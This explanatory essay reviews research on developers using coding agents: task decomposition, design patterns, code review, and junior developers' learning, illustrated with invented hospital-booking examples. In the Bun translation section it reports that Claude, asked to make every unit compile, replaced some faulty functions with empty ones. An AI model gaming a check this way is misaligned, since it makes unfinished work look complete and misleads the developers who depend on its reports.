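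One of them wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. The prompt described what a user would do and see, and excluded one part of the screen from the change. It then listed three steps: add a field to the data, respond to the number keys, and draw the score on the page. It named the function to update and ended by telling the agent to do only step 1.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for various tasks:

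| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Planning how to build one feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or anything that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Experienced developers mostly trusted agents to follow plans but disagreed about whether to let them make plans. Some who used agents for high-level planning wanted them to critique the developers' own ideas more than to produce a plan. One developer told the agent to challenge and double-check his proposal.

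The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for agents, because Huang and colleagues recruited people who had been active in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those they contacted responded. It also included no beginners for comparison and didn't measure whether the developers who kept control ended up with better software. The tools were also changing. One respondent said that a few months earlier you had to break tasks into fairly small pieces to get good results, whereas newer models could develop larger ones.

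In *Sharp Tools* (2025), developers used an agent to work on software issues and resolved about half of them. Those who solved an issue in increments did better than those who asked for the whole solution at once. This suggests that dividing the work helped, although the developers who divided it may also have been more careful.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, where one senior engineer used four agents to build a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four. The engineer delivered it in nine weeks, half the planned time, and accepted 90% of the agents' code without changing its structure. The work began with detailed specifications. The engineer then divided the code by how much judgement it needed, closely supervising the agent that wrote the business rules and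 letting another write infrastructure and other routine code on its own.

Undocumented assumptions in the bank's older systems were the most frequent cause of rework. Vilas Boas and colleagues concluded that the quality of the specifications and the engineer's knowledge of the bank limited the work, not the models' ability. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's own technology. Ines has twelve years of experience, but she could not have written such specifications in her first month at the hospital software company. The case is only an illustration, since it covers one project and the engineer was also the researcher who collected the data.

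### Unfamiliar work

A developer with little experience has to direct an agent through problems they have never seen. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) studied 10 juniors with at most one year of full-time experience and 10 seniors with at least five years, including at least one in a senior, staff or lead role.

On familiar work, both groups said they gave the agent small tasks and checked the results. One junior would not use AI for anything they didn't think they could do themselves.

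Seniors and juniors diverged on unfamiliar work. Seniors separated design from coding. They first asked the agent to trace how the existing code worked, draw a diagram or compare two designs, and then delegated small pieces to it. Juniors alternated between handing over the whole problem and refusing the agent's changes, and one compared coding with agents to free fall.

The juniors also had 30 minutes to fix a website for administrators that had three separate faults and froze without showing an error. One junior stopped the agent when its edits began to grow out of control, and found that the fix needed only three lines. Others did not want to read such large changes, so they rejected every suggestion and asked for a smaller one.

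The seniors never attempted this task; five helped devise it and the other five reviewed the juniors' work. Feng and colleagues were therefore partly comparing what juniors did under time pressure with what seniors said they usually do. Several juniors said they would not have used AI if they had had much more time. Experienced developers also give agents more control outside their field. Three of the 13 developers that Huang and colleagues observed were working on something unfamiliar and let the agent lead the coding, without necessarily reading the code. They still monitored its decisions, tested the program and rejected packages it tried to install.

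Agents may make this kind of work more common. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months. In the month they first published a commit that credited Claude as a co-author, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 a month (it is below one because people publish nothing in some months), and the number they used for the first time rose by 1.2. Developers who had kept to a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who already knew more.

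One objection is that a developer may install Claude Code because they have decided to write a program in Rust and don't know the language. The project would then be the reason for using both Rust and the agent, and Quispe and Xu accept that they can't rule this out. They also say they measured what developers can produce with the agent, not what they can write unaided. Both have ties to GitHub, which sells a competing agent.

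The study suggests that not knowing a programming language is less of a barrier than it used to be, but it provides less evidence about which developers, junior or senior, get past it. Quispe and Xu's theory assumes that an agent's work has no value to a developer who can't specify and check it, but they didn't measure that ability directly and used developers' earlier activity as a proxy. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, likewise conclude that agents shift developers' work from implementation towards the decisions that come before it.

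### One request, two ways of instructing an agent

Suppose the hospital's clinics want to reserve a room at the same time every week. Tom, an invented junior in his first month, knows the programming language but not the hospital. He asks the agent to add an option to repeat a booking weekly. It might write:

```
def repeat_weekly(booking, weeks):
    for week in range(1, weeks):
        start = booking.start + week * SEVEN_DAYS
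        create_booking(booking.room, start)
```

The loop is a standard plan and would pass a quick test. But suppose the system stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, which has no summer time. A London clinic reserves a room on Mondays at 9:00 for 12 weeks, starting on 5 October 2026. British clocks go back on 25 October, after the third booking, so the other nine are at 8:00. The function also saves the bookings one by one. If another clinic has the room in week six, the London clinic gets five bookings and an error message.

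| Tom's instruction | Act of decomposition |
|---|---|
| Add an option to repeat a booking every week. | None. Tom names the goal, and the agent chooses the parts. |
| Some clinics are showing at 8:00 instead of 9:00. Fix it. | None. Tom reports a symptom. |
| If the room is taken one week, skip that week. | Tom separates out one special case, after the agent has built the rest. |

When Tom reports the wrong times, the agent may well find the cause. It could instead add an hour to every repeat after 25 October, which would fix this series but put any series that starts in November at 10:00. Several novices in the jEdit experiment made the same kind of fix by hand.

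Ines has now worked on the hospital software for a year, and remembers the clock changes from the double-booking fault. She gives her instructions one at a time and checks each result:

| Ines's instruction | Act of decomposition |
|---|---|
| List everything that happens when someone creates, moves or cancels a booking. Change nothing yet. | Separates understanding the code from changing it, and finds where the new parts have to join it. |
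| Staff need to repeat a booking weekly, at the same local time, for up to 26 weeks. Leave out monthly repeats. | Sets the limits of the problem. |
| Write a function that takes the first date, the local time and the number of weeks, and returns all the dates and times. Test it across both clock changes. | Splits off a part that she can test by itself. |
| Run the existing double-booking check on every date. If the room is taken on any of them, save nothing and show staff the clashes. | Separates checking from saving, and reuses a part that already exists. |
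| Save the whole series together, then notify the door display and cleaning rota as for a single booking. | Joins the parts in a fixed order. |
| Let staff cancel one week or all the remaining weeks. | Separates a single week from the series. |

Ines had not planned the last instruction. While checking the saved bookings, she realised that a clinic might lose one Monday to a public holiday. The weeks therefore needed a shared record linking them, and she had to go back and change how the program saved a series. The designers in Guindon's study also discovered requirements partway through and had to revise their designs.

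The agent could probably have suggested most of Ines's divisions, but it would have had more trouble with the rule about clashes. Nobody at the hospital had written down that a staff meeting can skip a week but a patient who needs weekly treatment can't.

Tom could close much of the gap by asking the agent, before it writes any code, to list everything his request leaves open. A good agent would probably ask what to do when the room is taken, and perhaps about the clocks. Tom would then need to know the answers, or at least whom to ask.

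### How much of the planning could agents take over?

Some planning requires no knowledge of the organization the software is for, such as a hospital. Once someone has set the goal and decided how to measure success, the planner has to choose the next step, look at the result and choose again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this in AI research, using eight tasks such as selecting data to train a model on. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote all the code. The study therefore separates planning from coding much more cleanly than studies of software developers do.

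Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. Experts and models each had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor. The score measured how efficiently a model used that time, so a model that needed 10 hours to match what the expert had achieved in 20 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Among the leading models, this score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

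A model can therefore plan a series of experiments better than experienced people, at least when someone else has chosen the problem and supplied a quick, reliable score. Models did worse without the score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the tasks and described the goal only loosely, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts it was measured against had been able to see their scores.

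The models also had some poor planning habits. Claude Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. It also rarely repeated a run to check whether a small improvement was luck. The models and the experts did not differ in originality, however. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in 540 of the models' final submissions or in the experts' submissions.

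Choosing the problem is harder to test, because there may be no agreed right answer. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 questions, each a choice between two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

### Eleven days of planning at Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner planned a large software project with agents. Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, he used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

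His account shows who made which parts of the plan:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Translate everything at once, not gradually | Human |
| Keep the old structure and tidy it up later | Human |
| How to express Zig's usual constructions in Rust | Both, in about three hours of discussion |
| When the program should free each piece of memory | Claude, with other copies of Claude and then the human checking |
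| Try three files before the other 1,445 | Human |
| Split the program into about 100 units | Human |
| Where to put code that tied those units together in circles | Claude |

The human decisions came early and affected everything after them. Sumner chose to translate everything at once because that had worked better when he translated another program between languages by hand for the first version of Bun. Recalling a solution that worked before is the other habit of experienced programmers, and Sumner applied it to a whole project.

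Sumner also had to correct the process several times. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and early on they interfered with each other's unsaved changes. When he asked for every unit to compile, meaning that Rust would accept the code, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. In a blog post also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

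Some of this supervision may soon be unnecessary. In Anthropic's simulations of software teams, the proportion of pull requests merged fell as teams grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With the newer Sonnet 5, the proportion stayed high while the agents shared code with each other.

It is harder to see how an agent could supply the specification and tests that made the Bun project possible to check. The old program specified in full what the new one should do, and its tests made more than a million separate checks. Even then, 19 known faults got through. In one, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the step was removed too. The weekly clinics have no old program to copy, and nobody can write a test for a clash between two bookings until someone at the hospital decides which clinic gets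 the room.

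## Design patterns and code review when the code is generated

A coding agent can write Observer, or any other pattern in Gamma and colleagues' catalogue, within seconds, so developers no longer need to remember how to build one. They may still need to recognise which problems call for a pattern, and to notice when generated code breaks a pattern the project already uses.

### Juniors with and without ChatGPT

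For *AI-Assisted Code Refactoring*, Ampatzoglou, Arvanitou and colleagues tested ten junior developers with six months to three years of work experience in June 2025. All had volunteered through companies in Thessaloniki and had studied software engineering and Java. In this crossover experiment, the developers did two versions of the same type of task on each of five days, one with ChatGPT and one without, and had an hour for each.

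Each task supplied a small Java program with a design problem. The remedy was one of three design patterns or one of two design principles, which are more general rules. One principle is that programmers should be able to add features to a class without altering its existing code.

One program modelled clothing shops that could sell either vintage or modern clothes, but not both. The code let someone add a modern shirt to a vintage shop. The intended remedy was Abstract Factory, a pattern in which one object creates a family of matching items. A shop that gets all its stock from a vintage factory cannot end up with a modern shirt.

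The developers had to carry out five steps, and two of the researchers marked each out of 10. The table gives the average marks:

| Step | Patterns, no AI | Patterns, with AI | Principles, no AI | Principles, with AI | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | Better without AI |
| Say which qualities of the code it harms | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 | Better without AI, for patterns only |
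| Choose a pattern or principle | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 | None |
| Write the new code | 6.4 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.5 | Better with AI |
| Describe a later change that the new design makes easier | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 | None |

The strongest result is that ChatGPT improved juniors' scores for writing the code by 1.9 points on average (p = 0.003). Their scores for describing the problem were 1.1 points higher without it (p = 0.037), but this difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five steps.

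Two features of the experiment may also have favoured the unaided juniors. They had lecture notes on patterns and principles, but the instructions for the ChatGPT tasks did not mention any notes. Answers lost marks for listing lesser problems alongside the main one, as chatbots often do. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was free at the time, and the tasks were variations on textbook examples. A current agent would probably describe the problems better. No seniors took part, so the experiment does not show whether experience changes the result.

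Ampatzoglou and colleagues also rated how specific each prompt was, from "improve this code" to "apply the Strategy Pattern". Marks rose with each increase in specificity. Naming a pattern may have helped the model, but juniors who already knew the answer could also have written more specific prompts.

### Do agents reuse existing code?

In a large codebase, the proven solution is often a function that somebody has already written. If an agent writes a second version, anyone who later finds a bug in the logic has to fix both copies.

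*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 sequences of five tasks in established Python libraries. The tasks called for functions that the library already contained and, from the second task on, for functions that the agent had written earlier. Each task started a new session with no record of earlier conversations, but the agent's earlier code remained available, and the instructions listed its functions and encouraged the agent to reuse them. The study covered four models, each with two versions of the software that runs the agent, for a total of 3,000 tasks.

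| Average across all agents | Early in the sequence | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent looked at | 83.6% (first task) | 35.4% |
| Relevant functions of its own that it reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Sequences containing a rewritten copy of an existing function | 13.8% (first task) | 50.8% |

The agents had nearly always looked at their own earlier functions, so the copies did not result from a failure to find those functions. The share of tests passed barely changed over the sequence, so a team that relied on tests would not have noticed the copies.

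The values in the last row can only rise, because once a sequence contains one copy, it is counted from then on. A language model also wrote the reference solutions that determined which functions an agent should have used, so some agents may have lost marks for a different but reasonable design. No humans attempted the tasks.

Some evidence suggests that people duplicate less code than AI agents do. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to one open-source project, crewAI, and measured how closely each new function resembled any existing one. The highest score in each pull request averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Across a larger set of projects, reviewers' comments were no more negative in tone about agents' code than about people's. The paper suggests that reviewers overlook the duplication, but the tone of their comments doesn't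 establish this, because a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely.

Agents also tend to let their own designs deteriorate. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs and then extended them in several stages, without knowing what would come next. One program had to search Python files at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python's rules into the whole program would have to rewrite much of it twice, while one that put each language behind a common interface would only have to add new parts.

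Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity was in complicated functions. The average was 68% for programs written by agents and 34% for 473 human repositories. The proportion of redundant lines was 44% for agents and 19% for the repositories, but this comparison is less fair because the researchers wrote some of their redundancy rules to catch habits they had seen in agents.

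Telling GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid reduced its concentration of complexity from 49% to 21%, below the human average. However, the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with such instructions, most models' code still got worse from stage to stage.

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 26% of agents' commits to Java projects were meant to restructure code without changing what it does. These commits made classes slightly smaller and simpler, but did not consistently reduce the number of known design problems. People often fail at this too; in an earlier study the paper cites, fewer than 10% of their restructuring changes removed a design problem and more than 30% introduced one.

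### A fault that passing tests miss

Suppose hospital staff want to swap the rooms of two bookings. The hospital software uses Observer, so a booking's `move` function changes the room and then notifies everything on the booking's list, including the door display and the cleaning rota. An agent writes a new function and a test for it:

```
def swap_rooms(a, b):
    a.room, b.room = b.room, a.room

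def test_swap_rooms():
    a = booking_in("Room 1")
    b = booking_in("Room 2")
    swap_rooms(a, b)
    assert a.room == "Room 2"
    assert b.room == "Room 1"
```

The test passes, and so do all the older tests, because `move` still works. But `swap_rooms` changes the rooms without notifying anything, so the door displays will send both patients to the wrong room.

Tom, the junior, checks that the function swaps the rooms and approves it. Ines knows that the Observer pattern works only if every change sends a notification, so she looks for code that sets `room` outside `move` and finds it in the first line of the function.

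The obvious repair is to call `move` twice:

```
def swap_rooms(a, b):
    old_room = a.room
    a.move(b.room)
    b.move(old_room)
```

This introduces another fault. The first call sends its notifications while both bookings are in Room 2, so anything on the list that checks for clashes will report a double booking. Someone who has used Observer before may remember to finish the whole change before notifying anyone. Ines asks the agent to put the notification loop from `move` into its own function, `notify`, and to write:

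```
def swap_rooms(a, b):
    a.room, b.room = b.room, a.room
    a.notify()
    b.notify()
```

She also asks for a test that checks the door displays after a swap. An agent could easily have written that test if Tom had asked for it, but he would first have had to realise that a swap affects the displays, which don't appear in `move`.

### Who reviews agents' code?

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 pull requests that 1,701 developers made with agents on GitHub. They scored each developer by the share of the project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, then classed roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

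| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 390 | 1,311 |
| Pull requests made with agents | 1,456 | 7,971 |
| Accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Of those accepted, merged into the project's main version | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Of those accepted, edited by a developer first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Typical number of review comments per pull request | 3.6 | 2.0 |

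The acceptance rates are almost the same, but they are weak evidence of quality because developers were mostly accepting their own agents' work. The paper's figures imply that in about 93% of accepted pull requests, the developer who gave the agent the task also merged the result. Only 22% of accepted pull requests had any review comments. The finding that core developers checked more before merging is more informative.

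Some of their comments drew on knowledge of the existing code. One reviewer, for example, told the agent to use a different existing function throughout a file. About 18% of core developers' comments suggested another approach, though the mix of comments did not differ significantly between the groups.

A peripheral developer is not necessarily junior. Ines would be peripheral if she sent her first few changes to an open-source project. Cynthia and colleagues also left out anyone who had not opened a pull request before 2025, including many real beginners.

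Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, found a much larger gap. They divided 1,719 developers into two halves by their average number of commits per year on GitHub, and compared 22,953 pull requests made with agents. Those from the less experienced half:

- had an acceptance rate 31% lower;
- received 4.5 times as many review comments;
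- took 5.2 times as long to merge;
- contained 2.2 times as many commits and changed 1.5 times as many files.

For changes to documentation, for instance, projects accepted 75% of pull requests from the less experienced half and 93% from the other.

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that companies may not be able to replace experienced developers with novices who use agents unless they also add reviewers. They looked at new-feature pull requests from the less experienced half of developers, read the 15 with the most comments, and found two common problems. Some developers struggled with the project's build and test system, and one kept submitting changes just to adjust a time limit. Others submitted code that worked but did not follow the project's rules, such as those on privacy.

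The size of the gap is hard to interpret. A senior who writes private code at work and rarely uses GitHub would fall into the less experienced half. Very active developers may also merge changes to their own projects without waiting for a review, which would make their pull requests look quick and trouble-free. For routine maintenance, the more experienced half's pull requests received 0.13 comments on average, compared with 0.86 for the other half. The study also did not include a comparison with pull requests that the same people had written by hand. Less experienced contributors probably needed more review before agents existed, so the study does not show that agents widened the gap.

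### Are patterns still worth using?

Prechelt and colleagues advise choosing design patterns by default. This is a kind of insurance, since patterns add some structure now to make later changes easier.

One argument against design patterns is that agents make it unnecessary to prepare code for future changes. If an agent can rewrite the code whenever requirements change, developers can keep the simplest version until they need something else. The 11-day translation of Bun shows how quickly a very large codebase can be rewritten.

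Evidence from real projects gives this argument some support. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed 11.5% of the changes written by people, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% of those from Devin, another agent. Three other agents did about as well as people. No agent's code needed more follow-up changes per line than human code. However, people may have given agents easier tasks, and 90 days is a short time for duplicated code to cause trouble.

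The best reply is that agents also make patterns faster to build. Suppose Observer takes two extra hours to build by hand and has a 40% chance of saving eight hours later. The expected saving is 3.2 hours, so Observer is worth building. If an agent does all this work ten times faster, Observer takes 12 extra minutes and saves 19 on average. It is still worth building, but the choice matters much less.

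The balance therefore depends on work that agents speed up less, such as finding everything a change affects and checking the result. If a clear structure makes this work easier, patterns could become more valuable relative to the effort they take. In the study by Orlanski and colleagues, the share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 65% at the first stage to 36% at the last. This may partly be because agents had to build on their own poor designs, but the later stages may also have been harder.

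In *Conversation: LLMs and Building Abstractions* (2025), published on Fowler's website, the software consultants Unmesh Joshi and Martin Fowler argue that patterns are also valuable because developers need shared abstractions to instruct a model precisely. An abstraction is a named idea that stands for a more detailed arrangement of code, such as a "repository", the part of a program that stores and retrieves a certain kind of data. A developer who asks for a repository for customers leaves less of the design unspecified.

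Joshi and Fowler distinguish between discovering the right abstractions for a program and applying them. Joshi thinks developers should stay in control of the discovery, perhaps using a chat assistant to compare alternatives. Once the abstractions have clear names and tests, a model can do most of the repetitive work. He thinks reviewing the code afterwards is not enough, because people work out much of a design while writing the code, and reviews are less effective once the decisions are in it.

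This argument rests on experience, not measurements, and both men have written books about software design. But an experiment by Ma and colleagues fits it. They gave one agent different information about the functions it had written earlier:

| Information about earlier functions | Relevant functions reused |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Name, location and purpose of each | 67.8% |
| Full code of each | 29.2% |

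A short list of named parts helped far more than the code itself. But only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain some of the difference.

The strongest objection to Joshi and Fowler is that the developer may not need to know the vocabulary. Tom could describe what he wants in plain English, ask the agent which pattern fits, and have a second agent check that every room change sends a notification. A team could also describe its own abstractions in the instructions that agents read before each task, so a senior developer would have to explain them only once.

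This objection is most convincing for standard patterns, which appear in many books and programs. It is less convincing for abstractions a team has invented, because somebody has to notice them and write them down. Even then, an agent may not follow the written instructions. Even with the list, the agent tested by Ma and colleagues reused 83% of its relevant functions in the second task but only 59% in the fifth.

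## Whether juniors still learn the habits

Ines caught the missing notification in `swap_rooms` because she had worked with Observer before. Tom, who approved the change, will probably need similar experience to catch the next fault like it. But if an agent writes most of his code, he may finish hundreds of changes without solving the kinds of problems Ines learned from. However, he could also learn faster than she did, because he can ask the agent to explain any line as often as he likes.

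### How practice produces plans

People were thought to acquire programming plans, the arrangements of code that similar programs share, roughly by working them out again and again. A beginner who adds up some prices has to work out that the total starts at zero and that the addition goes inside the loop. A week later, the beginner counts visitors and has to work out nearly the same thing. After enough programs like these, the beginner can write the shared arrangement from memory.

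Students learn the limits of a plan by making mistakes. A student who starts the counter at 0 in Lane and VanLehn's number exercise gets a length of 7 instead of 8 and has to find out why. The student then knows both the plan and a case where it needs changing. Similarly, a student whose program crashes for the first time from dividing by zero learns to check for zero before dividing.

If an assistant writes the loop with the counter already starting at 1, the student gets the right answer without choosing the starting value or seeing what the wrong one does. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) suggest that using AI to generate code lets people finish the task while largely skipping the learning. They draw on theories of learning by doing, in which people acquire new concepts by completing real tasks.

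But students may not have to write all the code themselves. Lane and VanLehn's students seemed to get better at composing programs by answering questions about each step. A student could also study a generated loop and work out why the counter starts at 1. On this account, AI keeps students from forming plans only if it does the reasoning for them as well as writing the code.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

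Shen and Tamkin tested this on 52 programmers as part of an Anthropic research programme. The participants had to use Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a file. All wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

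Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. The instructions explained the parts of Trio they would need. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions on request.

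Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin did not test code writing, partly because a programmer can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI query.

People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Anthropic. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time limit may have hidden some of the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

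An earlier pilot with 20 people found a clearer time saving. The participants without AI struggled with ordinary Python, such as formatting text, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about this to the main trial. The assistant may have saved time in the pilot mainly on details that had little to do with Trio.

The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that people without AI ran into an average of three errors each, while people with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people to debug. This fits the account of how plans form, but the trial varied access to AI, not the number of errors, so it can't show that the errors caused the gap.

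### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of people using the assistant and identified six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
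| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%. The second group therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI, but finished only slightly faster.

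The participants chose how to use the assistant, so their choices may not have caused these differences. Someone who asks about concepts may already be more curious or a better programmer. If those 12 people would have scored above average without AI, using it may have lowered even their scores. The highest score is based on only two people.

The study provides good evidence that, when people work quickly on something new, access to a chat assistant reduces what they know a few minutes later. Participants received a flat $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who will need it next month. The study doesn't show that AI made them slower, although some readers assumed it proved that AI makes people slower and dumber, a claim the blogger Sean Goedecke examines in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

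The trial also provides less evidence about decomposition than about the other habit, because Shen and Tamkin had already divided the work into two small tasks and left participants little to break down. They expect coding agents to reduce learning even more, because people have to think less about what to ask, but they did not test this.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles. People could ask for AI help in the second of three phases, and those who did performed worse in the third, when they had to work alone. Making help easier to get led people to ask for it more often.

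### Practice records from competitive programmers

Plans take much longer than an hour to form. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), longer-term evidence is scarce because experiments that measure learning are small, and usage records from AI tools cover many people but don't show what they can do without AI. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

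*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looked for longer-term evidence in competitive programming. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Contest results determine each user's rating, much as in chess. Yao linked 2,480 of these users to finals of two contests that ban AI and usually supervise entrants in person: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individual students.

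Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs in people's practice:

- They solve more problems on the first attempt.
- They make fewer attempts at each problem they solve.
- They make fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure. This may be because people can't quickly fix code they did not write.

Yao combined these signs into a single score, which cannot show how someone used AI. One user might paste a problem into a chatbot and submit the answer. Another might ask it to explain a technique, then write and test a solution. Both could succeed on the first attempt, but only the second would have practised writing and testing a solution.

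Among active users with no link to the supervised contests, those with a more AI-like score after ChatGPT's release improved less. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain was 300 points. The difference is small, since a player with an 18-point advantage would win about 53% of games under the standard chess formula. Among users linked to the supervised contests, Yao found no statistically significant difference.

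The gap between the two groups was larger among people who had started competing more recently. This table converts Yao's estimates to the same unit, one standard deviation:

| First rated contest | Difference in rating gain, other users | Difference in rating gain, users linked to supervised contests |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | -6 | -4 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | -16 | 0 |
| After Copilot's preview launch in June 2021 | -34 | +20 |

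Only the -16 and the -34 are statistically significant. The +20 is very uncertain, since it comes from 260 people.

The pattern was reversed at the ICPC. Among finalists who started competing after Copilot's launch, those whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI. A shift toward AI-like practice that was one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.16 more problems solved, relative to the same association among people who started before 2019. The average was 4.8 problems.

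Yao's explanation is that AI can either replace practice or support it. In the model behind the study, a person's unaided skill depends on effort and AI use:

```
skill = L(effort, AI use), where L(0, AI use) = 0
```

Yao assumed that AI makes effort more productive. People who let AI replace practice gain no skill, so contests that ban AI filter them out, and the remaining AI users are mostly those it helped. This would explain all three results, but Yao did not observe the filtering directly.

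### Did AI cause the difference?

The score may not measure AI use. People who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT existed, solved problems on the first attempt about as often as later starters did at the same stage of their careers. The change in practice was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have helped most. Yao accepts that AI alone does not explain the change.

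The Codeforces rating also does not measure skill without AI. Nobody supervises the site's contests, and the site does not enforce the ban on AI it introduced in September 2024. Some users' ratings may have risen less because they were worse at using AI during contests.

In the open group, users whose own practice became more AI-like did not clearly gain less than others, which also weakens the idea that the change in practice slowed them down. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.048), and could be close to zero once Yao allowed for the different rates at which people stopped practising.

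The ICPC result depends on only 67 recent starters, and each score is for a team of three. Yao's main calculation gave a p-value of 0.028, but other ways of calculating the uncertainty gave values from 0.04 to 0.18. University coaching could also help explain why AI-like practice was not associated with slower progress among contestants.

The study therefore gives reason to suspect that AI slows some learners, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the difference. Also, most of the people studied were not beginners, because Yao included users outside the supervised contests only if their rating had reached 1,400.

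### When AI helped people learn

The clearest signs that AI can help people learn come from outside programming. Yao describes a chess study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves and saw the consequences quickly. A programmer who asks an assistant for a finished function gets much less of this practice.

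Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant for customer support agents. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they did not depend on it for all their gains. They may have learned from its suggestions, though some of the improvement could also have come from ordinary experience.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high school mathematics compared two kinds of AI help. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower grades in an exam where no one could use AI. Students with a tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not fall. The hints prevented the harm, but the trial did not show that students learned more with an AI tutor than without one.

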